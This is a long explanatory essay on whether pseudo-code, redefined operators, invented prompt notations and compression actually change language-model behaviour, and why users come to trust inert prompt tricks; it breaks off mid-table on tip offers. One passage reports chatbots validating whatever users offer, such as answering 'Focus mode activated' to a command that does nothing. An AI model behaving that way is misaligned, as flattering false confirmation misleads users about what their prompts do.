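In *PGPO*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents (models that carry out tasks step by step) to write a plan before acting, either in prose or in pseudo-code. The pseudo-code plans gave the best results in 10 of 12 settings, which covered simulated household chores and online shopping. Because the agents using prose also planned first, the advantage can't come just from writing something before acting. Plans in full executable code did worse, apparently because such long plans were hard for the models to generate.

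Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the meaningless-symbol control to training. In the 3,331 experiments reported in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, they fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on code altered in various ways. Some versions replaced keywords such as `if` with nonsense words, and others translated the program into an imaginary language or added absurd comments. Models trained on this hard-to-read code often did about as well as those trained on the original. Training on pseudo-code or flowcharts also often worked as well as training on real code, except when the model had to write programs. Numbered steps in plain prose generally did worst. Models therefore seem to benefit from training on regular structure, even when the individual words mean little. Because these experiments tested training, they don't show that pseudo-code will improve a prompt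 for a finished chatbot.

### When plus means minus

Pseudo-code can improve a model's answer even if the model doesn't follow it as a program. To tell whether the model follows it, a test needs rules that conflict with what the model has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, PLSemanticsBench, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, with formal rules that define what every symbol does.

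The rule for addition looks like this:

```
    v3 = v1 + v2
--------------------
 ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
```

The step below the bar can take place if the line above it holds. The letter σ is the program's state, which is the current value of each variable. The plus sign below the bar is a symbol in the program, and the one above it is ordinary addition. The researchers can redefine the program's symbol as subtraction by changing only the upper plus sign to a minus.

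Suppose that *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, and the program contains `ans = (x + y)`. The run then goes as follows:

| Step | Usual rules | Plus means subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Look up x | 5 + y | 5 + y |
| Look up y | 5 + 3 | 5 + 3 |
| Apply the rule for + | 8 | 2 |
| Store the result | ans = 8 | ans = 2 |

In the swapped version, plus and minus trade meanings, as do multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", and other pairs. A third version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen, and the rules define each letter. The correct answers came from real interpreters.

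The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models correctly predicted the final values of all variables. The programs were short and human-written, with a median of 19 lines. The rules here use the notation shown above, which describes a program's run in very small steps.

| Model | No rules given | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
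| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy of up to 90 percent falls by as much as 40 to 60 points. Some individual drops are much larger, such as DeepSeek-Qwen-32B's fall from 95 to 3 percent. That model could clearly follow a program and use a symbol it had hardly ever seen, but it failed when a familiar symbol had an unfamiliar meaning.

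The models probably didn't fail because they misunderstood the notation. In a preliminary test, most of them matched the formal rules, including the swapped ones, to English descriptions almost perfectly. Reasoning step by step more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the usual rules but left it at 3 percent under the swapped rules, probably because the model was still applying the usual rules, only more carefully.

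Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It lost one point under the swap, so language models can put stated rules ahead of habit, at least in short programs. The study includes no models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, so its low scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

The way the rules are written also greatly affects whether a model follows them. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with rules in a second notation, K, which describes the same language in larger steps. Under the swap, QwQ-32B's score rose from 7 percent with the first notation to 71 percent with K, while o3-mini's fell from 63 percent to 41. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that follows one version of a formal specification in a prompt will follow an equivalent one. For the simpler models, adding a specification could even reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B predicted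 50 percent of the final states correctly without any rules and about 30 percent with them, although the rules only restated the symbols' usual meanings.

### Long runs

Every model did worse on longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69 percent under the usual rules and 39 percent under the swap. GPT-5-mini fell from 55 percent to 17 percent.

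In the hardest task, the models had to write out the entire run of a short program, with every rule and intermediate state in order. Only four of the 11 models ever got a complete run right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35 percent, both with swapped meanings and with new symbols. It scored 32 percent with the usual rules, so unfamiliar meanings don't explain its failures.

A score of 35 percent sounds worse than it is, because a single slip anywhere makes the whole run wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of getting *n* steps right is:

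```
P(all n steps right) = q^n
```

The median run of these programs has 20 steps, so a model needs a *q* of about 0.95 to get 35 percent of such runs right. That would be good accuracy for a person working through the program by hand, but far too low for a computer.

### Predicting whether a program fails

Writing out a long program run tests clerical accuracy as well as understanding, so some of the same researchers designed a task with a very short answer. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a program would finish normally or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. They used the same programming language and introduced five kinds of error, such as dividing by zero or using an undeclared variable. All the models were open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral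 families.

On the short human-written programs, the median loss of accuracy was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 points with new symbols. In PLSemanticsBench, the swap did more damage, and a difference between the tasks probably explains much of this reversal. Here, the swap doesn't change `break`, `continue`, variable declarations or the remainder sign, so four of the five kinds of error look the same as before. Only division by zero looks different. The asterisk now means division, so `3045 * 0` is an error and `3045 / 0` is not.

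A model that ignored the swap would thus go wrong mainly on the division-by-zero programs, which make up a sixth of the set, and would lose about 17 points. When it reasoned step by step, Ministral-3-14B fell from 99 percent to 79 with one notation and 78 with the other. Other strong models lost similar amounts. The modest median loss is therefore compatible with models relying almost entirely on habit where the new rule makes a difference. The errors are also consistent with this. Accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and the strongest models' most common mistake on these programs was to declare a faulty program sound.

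New symbols affect more of the test, because they also replace the words `break` and `continue`. Yet with new symbols, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B's score fell only from 99 to 98 percent when the rules were written in K. It fell from 98 to 88 percent in the other notation, so the way the rules were written again mattered a lot.

Some answers marked wrong were partly right. For one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B correctly spotted a remainder operation with a divisor of zero but was marked wrong for citing rule 24 instead of rule 23. On short programs, though, models made such mix-ups much less often than they accepted faulty programs as sound.

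Both studies suggest that redefining a familiar symbol in a prompt is risky, because the model has to suppress the old meaning every time the symbol appears. A new symbol avoids that conflict, but the model then has only the prompt's definition to rely on. An ordinary word with the right meaning, such as "subtract", avoids both problems.

### Imitating a run and executing one

An interpreter, the program that runs code, stores the value of each variable in memory and applies the same rule the same way every time. A language model instead predicts text that fits the program. It may write out every step, or recognise the kind of program and go straight to the usual answer. In an example from Marinov and colleagues, a model trained on many sorting programs may answer with a sorted list even if someone has redefined the comparison so that the program no longer sorts.

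The two approaches can give the same answers for a long time. On a set of programs with a median run of 180 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 94 percent of the final states correctly under the usual rules. By the formula above, a model that worked through each step could get only about one step in 3,000 wrong to reach that score. Yet when the same model wrote out the steps of much shorter runs, fewer than a third were free of mistakes. Some of those mistakes may be mislabelled rules that don't affect the result. But the model may also reach many of its answers by shortcuts, such as recognising a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 and giving 5,050. Shortcuts are often correct, and people use them too, but they fail when a program only resembles a familiar one.

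Much changes if the harness lets the model run code. The model writes a program, the harness passes it to an interpreter, and the output comes back as new text in the model's input. The interpreter has no trouble with a plus sign that means subtraction. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that Python and several other languages let programmers redefine operators, as in this example:

```
class Swapped(int):
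    def __add__(self, other):
        return int(self) - int(other)

print(Swapped(5) + Swapped(3))    # prints 2
```

This prints 2 on every run, regardless of how many ordinary additions were in the model's training data. But the interpreter guarantees only the execution. The model still has to call the tool, write a program that matches the request, and report the output correctly. If it writes ordinary Python and leaves out the user's redefinition of the plus sign, the interpreter will print 8 on every run.

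In the refund example, no interpreter can run `wants_refund`, because deciding what a customer wants takes a judgment about language. The model can make that judgment and return "yes" or "no", and a few lines of real code can do the rest, such as sending every refund above 100 euros to a manager. If the whole procedure stays in the prompt as pseudo-code, the model also has to apply the 100-euro limit, and an `if` in pseudo-code is no more binding than an "if" in a prose instruction or in a coding agent's rule file.

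## Invented prompt languages

Pseudo-code borrows its conventions from programming, but some people invent a notation for prompts, with its own symbols, keywords or grammar. MetaGlyph uses mathematical signs that should already be in a model's training data, while SynthLang comes with a dictionary for its symbols. PromptMN and FASTRIC are specification languages, which divide a task into labelled parts but leave most of it in English. Only MetaGlyph's inventor used meaningless symbols as a control.

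### MetaGlyph: mathematical signs without a key

van Gassen designed MetaGlyph to shorten instructions without teaching the model anything new. It has six signs: ∈ for "belongs to", ¬ for "not", ∩ for "both conditions apply", → for turning one thing into another, ⇒ for "if... then", and ∘ for doing one step after another. The names of categories and actions stay in English. An instruction to pick the mammals from a list and leave out the birds looks like this:

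```
∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select
```

The control version of this line would be something like `⊙(mammal) ⊗ ⊕(bird) ⊙ select`. Neither version came with an explanation of the signs.

Van Gassen tested eight models on four types of task, with 50 to 200 examples of each type. The tasks were selecting items from a list, extracting kinds of risk from technical reports, applying several conditions at once, and following if-then rules, such as labelling employees "internal" and then putting their names in lower case. Four of the models were open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, one was the much larger open model Kimi K2, and three were commercial.

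The symbolic prompts were 62 to 81 percent shorter than the prose when measured by splitting the text at spaces, a method that favours symbols. By this count, "Belongs to the category of mammals" has six pieces and `∈(mammal)` has one, which makes it 83 percent shorter. But a tokenizer would probably split `∈(mammal)` into four to six tokens, because the brackets count and ∈ alone may take up to three. The symbolic version of this phrase is then at most a third shorter, and possibly no shorter at all.

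The next table shows how often, in percent, the output obeyed each sign:

| Model | ∈ | ∩ | → | ⇒ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 33.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 91.3 | 21.4 | 0 | no data |

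The same sign can work well in one model and fail in another. Van Gassen has a plausible explanation for the failures of ∩. The sign joins two sets in mathematics but two conditions in MetaGlyph, and models often read a line containing it as a simple list. The scores of zero for the plain arrow are harder to believe. One example of its use is "items → select", and several models did select items, so the scoring may have missed something.

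van Gassen also sees a U-shaped pattern, in which mid-sized models do worse than both small and very large ones, and suggests that training to follow instructions biased them towards ordinary language. But all eight models had that training, so the comparison can't test this idea.

### What the meaningless symbols showed

The control figures use a different measure, which is how often two prompts produced identical outputs, correct or not. Prompts with meaningless symbols never produced the same output as prose prompts, while prompts with the real symbols did so in 75 percent of Gemini's selection tasks and 62 percent of Qwen's extraction tasks. This is good evidence that the symbols' meaning mattered for those two pairs of model and task.

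Most of the other results are much weaker. In 16 of the 32 combinations of model and task, neither the real symbols nor the meaningless ones ever matched prose. The real symbols matched it more than 10 percent of the time in only five combinations.

Kimi K2's results suggest that exact matching is a flawed measure. On selection tasks, the model was right 90.8 percent of the time with prose and 100 percent with symbols, so both prompts must have led to a correct answer in at least 90.8 percent of cases. Yet the outputs were identical in only 8 percent, probably because the answers differed in layout, order or wording. If exact matching misses that much agreement for the real symbols, it could also miss it for the meaningless ones. Accuracy with the control prompts would have been a better comparison, but the results tables don't include it.

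Kimi K2's perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the 36 percent for ∈, since the selection tasks depend on that sign. Easy tasks may partly explain the score. In the example above, no mammal is a bird, so a model that ignored `¬(bird)` would still answer correctly. The table of signs has no figures for ¬.

The figures for GPT-5.2 need the most caution. The model often wrapped its JSON in a code fence, which the scoring program couldn't read, and the experiment ran out of money before the last tasks were finished. Its figure of 91.3 percent for ∈ comes only from selection tasks. According to the paper's text, the program could read 99 percent of those replies, but a note under one table gives 18 percent.

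### SynthLang: a notation with a dictionary

SynthLang dates from January 2025 and mixes symbols, Chinese characters and abbreviations. ruvnet (2025), in *SynthLang*, gives this example for managing investments:

```
↹ •portfolio
IF Tech|Energy >30% => shift5%->Healthcare
Σ "finalAlloc"
```

In the dictionary, ↹ means "focus" or "filter" and Σ means "summarise". The sign ⊕, which van Gassen used as a meaningless symbol, means "combine". The example is a prompt to look at a portfolio, move 5 percent into healthcare if technology or energy makes up more than 30 percent, and summarise the result.

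ruvnet claims that SynthLang needs 40 to 70 percent fewer tokens than English, with equal or better results in translation, summarising and classification. The text names the measures for these tasks but gives no scores. The token counts are estimates, and some look wrong. The English version of the portfolio example has 19 words, which ruvnet puts at about 55 tokens, compared with 22 for SynthLang. Nineteen words with a few numbers would more likely take about 30 tokens. That would reduce the saving from 60 percent to about a quarter.

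Some of the saving also comes from leaving out part of the task. One English prompt contains instructions to translate a French sentence about a mountain in spring into Chinese and to write a short summary in English. The SynthLang version has an estimated 25 tokens instead of 80, but it omits the instruction to translate into Chinese. It has instructions to focus on the word "montagne" and to summarise in English. In the sample reply, the only Chinese is 山, the character for "mountain".

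ruvnet says that a model needs fine-tuning or some other teaching to interpret the symbols reliably, and recommends changing the tokenizer so that each symbol is a single token. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can't change its tokenizer, and for most people the only practical way to teach it the language is to put the dictionary in the prompt. The dictionary then adds to the length:

```
net saving = tokens saved by the symbols − tokens in the key
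```

By ruvnet's figures, the portfolio example saves 33 tokens. If the key takes 300 tokens, a prompt needs ten such instructions to be shorter than its plain English version.

### PromptMN: keywords with a percent sign

PromptMN, published in June 2026, uses 48 fixed tokens, most of them short keywords that begin with a percent sign. A request for travel plans might look like this:

```
%role travel agent;
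%goal plan a weekend in Lyon;
%mustnot { suggest flights; }
%out a table with one row per day;
```

The prompt's writer can put the parts in any order, because the model is supposed to sort them by function. Someone who has never seen PromptMN can understand this prompt, and a capable model very likely can too. The words "role", "goal" and "must not" would still show what each line is for without the percent signs and semicolons.

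Dovdon (2026), in *PromptMN*, attached the language's full specification to every test prompt and showed a handful of examples. In one, four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had to run a short procedure to determine whether 23 is prime, and all four correctly answered "true". But models this capable know that 23 is prime, so they could have answered without following the procedure. A better test would change the procedure so that it gives an unexpected result, as the experiments with redefined operators did.

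Dovdon describes the results as demonstrative rather than conclusive and lists a large comparison with plain prompts as future work. The specification also uses tokens in every prompt, so Dovdon suggests shortening it or using a program to attach only the definitions each prompt needs.

### FASTRIC: a conversation as a state machine

A FASTRIC prompt describes a conversation as a finite state machine, which is a list of states and the rules for moving between them. It uses no special symbols. Jin (2025) tested FASTRIC with a maths tutor for young children. The child chooses EASY or HARD, answers a question, and then types MORE for another question at the same level or CHANGE to switch levels.

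Jin wrote the tutor's instructions at four levels of detail, all in English. This line is from the most detailed version:

```
If your command is "MORE", I will stay in this step
```

Three models each went through the same scripted lesson 20 times per version. The lesson had 21 turns, and the score is the share of turns completed before the model's first mistake. These are the averages:

| Model | Version 1 (least detailed) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 (most detailed) |
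|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Jin concludes that every model has its own best level of formality, but ChatGPT-5's fall from 0.90 to 0.39 seems to have a more specific cause, which Jin also reports. The scripted child typed "more" in lowercase, and the model rejected it because the prompt said "MORE". A run that ends there scores 0.29, with six of 21 turns correct. If 17 of the 20 runs ended there and the other three were perfect, the average would be 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.26, matching the published figures. The difference in capitalization may therefore explain the whole fall.

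It's also debatable whether this was the model's mistake. Only version 4 tells the tutor to treat anything except "MORE" or "CHANGE" as invalid and to repeat the options. A model that follows this instruction literally should reject lowercase "more", as a strict computer program would.

The versions differ in content as well as in formality. At one point the child answers "yes" to the choice between MORE and CHANGE, and the tutor gets credit only if it repeats the options, but versions 1 to 3 have no rule for this case. Version 1 doesn't tell the tutor to mark the child's answers, although the scoring requires it. So its low scores may be due to missing instructions that a few sentences of ordinary prose could have supplied.

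DeepSeek-V3.2 completed all 60 runs with versions 2 to 4 without a mistake. This is good evidence of control in this one lesson, but it falls short of the "procedural guarantees" that Jin hopes for, because 60 faultless runs can't rule out an occasional failure.

### Symbols, key or plain words?

A prompt in an invented language may work because the model learned the symbols in training, because a key explains them, or because the plain words left in the prompt indicate the task. In MetaGlyph, those words include "mammal" and "select", while FASTRIC prompts are written entirely in plain words.

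An experiment could tell these explanations apart by giving a model the same task in several versions. Suppose the list of animals is cat, parrot, cow, eagle and goldfish:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Prose | Select the pets that are not mammals. |
| Symbols with key | ∈ means "belongs to", ∩ means "and", ¬ means "not". Select: ∈(pet) ∩ ¬(mammal) |
| Symbols without key | Select: ∈(pet) ∩ ¬(mammal) |
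| Meaningless symbols with key | ◧ means "belongs to", ◨ means "and", ◩ means "not". Select: ◧(pet) ◨ ◩(mammal) |
| Words alone | Select: pet, mammal |

The first four versions have the same content, and the last shows how well a model does by guessing. The right answer is parrot and goldfish. A model that overlooks "not" would choose the cat, and a model that reads the line as a list of wanted categories would choose everything except the eagle. These mistakes would go unnoticed in the mammals-and-birds example.

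The scoring program should compare the animals in each reply with the correct ones, regardless of order or layout. It should also count tokens, including those in the key, with the model's own tokenizer. A real test would need many tasks of this kind.

Suppose a model scores 96 percent with prose, 95 with mathematical symbols and a key, 70 with the same symbols and no key, 94 with meaningless symbols and a key, and 20 with the words alone. The mathematical symbols would then carry some meaning for the model even without a key, since adding them to the words raises the score by 50 points. But with a key, meaningless symbols would work about as well, and so would ordinary prose. If meaningless symbols with a key scored only 75, the mathematical symbols would be contributing something that a key can't replace.

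None of the four inventors ran this experiment. Van Gassen left the key out of every version, and Dovdon included it in every prompt. The closest evidence comes from Thimmaiah and colleagues' work on program rules, where the strongest models did about as well with unfamiliar symbols as with the usual ones, as long as the prompt defined them. For models like these, the definition probably matters more than the choice of symbols.

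### The case for brevity

Shorter prompts save money, and models can evidently read very condensed text. However, the best measurements come from research on shortening documents rather than instructions.

In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 4,081 passages in a dialect with about 40 symbols, in which `HEAT→EXPANSION` means that heat causes expansion. The rewrites had 41.5 percent fewer tokens on average, though a few short, dense passages grew, in the worst case by 57 percent. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 99.1 percent of questions about the main facts using the rewrites. It scored 99.0 percent when the original passages were instead shortened by a program that deletes the half of the tokens it ranks as least important.

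On small details, GPT-4o scored 96.5 percent with Telegraph English and 93.3 percent with the deletion program. But the Telegraph English passages kept 58.5 percent of their tokens on average, while the deletion program's kept 50 percent, so the extra length may explain part of the difference.

In one error that would be serious in an instruction, the rewriting turned a deadline of 30 calendar days into "30D", and the model could no longer tell whether these were calendar or business days. People who invent their own notation can easily overlook such losses. For example, Hardeman and Elaine (2026) described a notation for system instructions and guidelines as "lossless" in *Discovery & Implementation of "Option 2 Symbolic Logic Graphs"*, a July post on a Google forum for developers.

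Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, dropped the fixed symbols. They let models write their own shorthand, mixing languages, emojis and arrows, and gave the reading model no key. By the team's measure, the shorthand preserved 99.5 percent of the meaning at 27.9 percent of the original length. So a model can interpret unfamiliar notation without an explanation, at least when another model wrote it and the surrounding words give enough clues.

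The results depended heavily on which model wrote the shorthand. In a reading comprehension test, six models kept at least 95 percent of their normal accuracy with texts that GPT-5.4 had condensed, but only 74 to 81 percent with texts condensed by a Kimi model. Models also tended to reason longer before answering when they read the shorthand. DeepSeek's reasoning grew from 473 tokens with the original texts to 773 with GPT-5.4's shorthand and 2,493 with Kimi's, which offsets some of the reduction in prompt length.

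*Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) warns that results from tests on meeting summaries, question answering and mathematics may not carry over to the messier instructions that AI agents receive. This caution is reasonable because a condition missing from an instruction can affect every case the instruction covers, whereas a detail missing from a document matters only if someone asks about it.

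### The case for checkable structure

Labelling the parts of a prompt is useful even if it makes no difference to the model. If every prohibition in a prompt follows `%mustnot`, a program can list them all, warn the author when there are none, and show a reviewer which ones have changed since the last version. PromptMN doesn't support this yet because it lacks a formal grammar and a parser, as Dovdon acknowledges. Dovdon also suggests asking a model to restate a request in PromptMN before it starts work, so that the user can spot wrong assumptions.

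FASTRIC offers something similar for conversations. Because the state machine defines the right move for every turn, Jin could see exactly where a lesson went wrong, including the trouble with "more". That would be much harder with only a loose description of a good tutor.

Neither benefit requires an invented language. A company could agree on ordinary headings such as "Goal" and "Must not", and a program could check those just as easily. Very dense notation can even make a prompt harder to understand. University students answered fewer questions correctly when Zhu and colleagues gave them the condensed texts instead of the originals. People who struggle to read a set of rules are also less likely to notice that one is missing.

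Even a finished parser for PromptMN would check only the prompt. It could confirm that the line about flights has the right brackets and a semicolon, but someone would still have to read the model's travel plan to see whether it includes a flight.

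## Why users come to believe in prompt syntax that does nothing

People usually trust a prompt trick because they added a symbol or slogan and the next answer was better. But a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the addition. An addition that leaves the success rate unchanged can still change individual answers, as almost any change to a prompt can, which makes it harder to recognise that the addition doesn't help.

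### How an inert mark can seem to work

Suppose a user believes that three diamonds at the top of a prompt make the model concentrate, and adds them only after a bad answer. The model gets this user's requests right 60 percent of the time, with or without diamonds. Out of 100 requests, 40 fail. The user sends those 40 again with diamonds, and 24 succeed. About as many would have succeeded if sent again unchanged, but the diamonds appear to have made the difference. In practice, some requests are hard and keep failing, so fewer would succeed on the second try, with or without diamonds.

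The model's replies can strengthen the belief that such syntax works. If someone types "FOCUS MODE ON", the model may well answer "Focus mode activated". It produces this reply as a likely continuation of the conversation, so the reply is no evidence that a focus mode exists. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a set of case studies of chatbot conversations, found that chatbots validate what users offer at every stage, and argues that this adds to users' trust. The case studies are only analogous, because they concern whole conversations rather than commands, but the same tendency would lead a model to confirm a command that does nothing.

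Then people share their successes. Suppose 1,000 people each try the diamonds 20 times. By luck alone, about 16 of them will get at least 17 right answers, and about 21 will get seven or fewer. The lucky ones have something to post, while the unlucky ones probably stop using diamonds. People who read the posts see what look like 16 independent confirmations that the trick works.

Prompts spread through social media. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people who use Microsoft's assistant Copilot, one participant described seeing posts all over social media like "if you want this, give ChatGPT this prompt". *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) examined Reddit discussions about the chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. About 8 percent of the discussions dealt with custom prompts or instructions meant to counter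 this, and one user had built a "structured prompt package" with several modes. These are users' own reports, with no comparison of the chatbot's responses with and without the package.

Researchers can make the same mistake by changing a prompt until the model gives the result they want. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, in which a scientist analyses data in many ways and publishes the analysis that gives the desired result. The paper considers it a serious omission not to report how many prompts failed before one succeeded.

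### The best of ten useless marks

Trying several marks and keeping the best seems more careful than trusting a single success, but it can mislead just as badly. Suppose someone tests ten inert marks 20 times each, and the true success rate is 60 percent for all of them. The typical error in each measured rate is:

```
standard error = square root of (0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.11
```

In ten random draws from a bell curve, the largest lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The winner's measured rate will therefore be about:

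```
0.60 + 1.54 × 0.11 ≈ 0.77
```

The best of ten useless marks will look like a 17-point improvement on average, according to a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation puts its average score at 76 percent. There is a 74 percent chance that at least one of the ten gets 15 or more of 20 answers right.

The remedy is to test the winner again on new requests. Its expected score is then 60 percent, or 12 out of 20. A user who doesn't know about this effect might see the drop and conclude that the company has made the model worse.

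Small improvements are also hard to detect when they are real. Suppose one mark truly raises the success rate from 60 to 65 percent. The usual formula for the number of tries per version is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470
```

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference. With 20 tries per version instead of 1,470, the better version would come out ahead only about 56 percent of the time, behind 31 percent of the time, and tied the rest of the time.

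Testing both versions on the same requests can reduce the number of tries needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Large effects also take far fewer tries to detect. About 30 per version are enough to tell 60 percent from 90 percent, so people can usually trust their impression of a switch that turns a model's reasoning off. They are much more likely to be wrong about a mark that is supposed to make answers slightly better.

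### What studies of users have found

None of the human studies described here tested whether people given a meaningless symbol came to believe it worked. The best-controlled ones deal with beliefs about AI systems, which are only analogous to beliefs about prompt syntax.

In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave 75 people 40 word-unscrambling puzzles each without help and 40 with a nonexistent AI. Participants were told that the AI read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, but afterwards they still rated the version with the imaginary AI more favourably.

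The first experiment used separate groups, and its results were more mixed. People who believed that the program responded to their mistakes expected to do better and later thought they had, but the webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. People could easily have checked the story about mistakes, since a series of wrong answers should have led to easier puzzles. The puzzles came in random order, yet this group agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people remembered the easy puzzles that followed a mistake better than the times when no easy puzzle followed. A user who remembers mainly the good answers that followed a symbol would be making the same error.

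Later studies had similar results. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that the placebo effect persists even when the AI is described negatively. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

A belief can also change the conversation. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports an experiment in which people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the team told some of the 310 participants that the chatbot cared about them, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it would try to deceive them. In the first group, 88 percent believed the description, compared with 79 percent in the second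 and 44 percent in the third. The first group also rated the chatbot's advice higher, although the descriptions had nothing to do with the software. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too. Someone who believes in a magic phrase may likewise write the rest of the prompt with more care and get a better answer for that reason.

Other studies looked at prompting directly, though mostly at plain instructions. *Why Johnny can't prompt* (2023) describes how people without AI expertise tried to turn a chatbot that listed recipe steps into a professional chef who jokes with an amateur and checks that each step is done. They used BotDesigner, a tool for building GPT-3 chatbots with ordinary language, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective*. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them, without testing them systematically. They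 tended to overgeneralise, drawing broad conclusions from single successes or failures, according to a summary by Chuniversiteit. They also expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would.

The Copilot users also had theories about their prompts, such as the reasonable one that a more detailed prompt produces a more detailed answer. But when Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. This way of thinking protects a belief from contrary evidence, because a user can credit the diamonds when a prompt works and assume they were in the wrong place when it doesn't.

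### Wording or missing information?

Students who are learning to program often say that their prompts fail because they don't know the right technical words. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a program should do and described the program in words. A model then wrote the program, and software checked whether it worked. If it failed, the student could revise the description or give up.

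One task was to calculate a grocery bill with tax. A student's first description explained the multiplication, the sum and the tax, but the program failed some of the tests. The student then added that a result with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, which could not be inferred from the first description, and the new program passed.

To measure the effect of wording alone, the team replaced technical terms in the prompts with other terms that students use, and replaced students' terms with the technical ones. It tested 65 such replacements on three newer models, generating 200 programs for each prompt. Correcting a student's unusual term never produced a statistically reliable gain. Some replacements of technical terms with students' terms did harm, mostly where the new word meant something else. In Python, for instance, a "set" is a different type of data from a list,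 and "print" is a different instruction from "return".

To measure the effect of information, the team listed the facts each task required, which it called clues, and followed 290 series of student attempts. A student's last prompt succeeded 90 percent of the time when it contained every clue and 29 percent of the time when it lacked at least one. The gap remained when the team ran these last prompts on newer models. A GPT-4o model, for example, succeeded on 86 percent of the prompts that contained every clue and 46 percent of those that lacked at least one.

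These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the clues. The team compiled its lists partly by looking at successful prompts, and students who left out a clue may have written weaker prompts in other ways. The wording experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only one term, but it tested vocabulary, not symbols or tags.

Some students went in circles, changing the prompt and getting the same wrong behaviour as before. Only 30 percent of the series with such a circle ended in success, compared with 72 percent of the others. Within the circles, 66 percent of the edits only reworded or rearranged existing information, and 90 percent involved prompts that still lacked a clue. Of the 44 series that got out of a circle, 13 did so by adding a new clue, 20 by adding detail to an old one, and seven through a trivial edit. The students who made those trivial edits had good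 reason to think they had solved the problem.

Webson and Pavlick found that earlier models learned as fast from many irrelevant instructions as from good ones. But those models also learned from solved examples, which contained the information that an irrelevant instruction lacked. A user who puts a strange instruction above good examples can easily credit the instruction for an improvement that came from the examples.

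### Tips, threats and politeness

Some tricks are popular enough for researchers to have tested them. After a social media post claimed that offering a model a tip improves its answers, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, added such offers to 11,000 questions from 11 tasks. They ran the test around the end of 2023 on ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

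| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Tip of $1 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| Tip of $10 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Tip of $1,000 | 47.8 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

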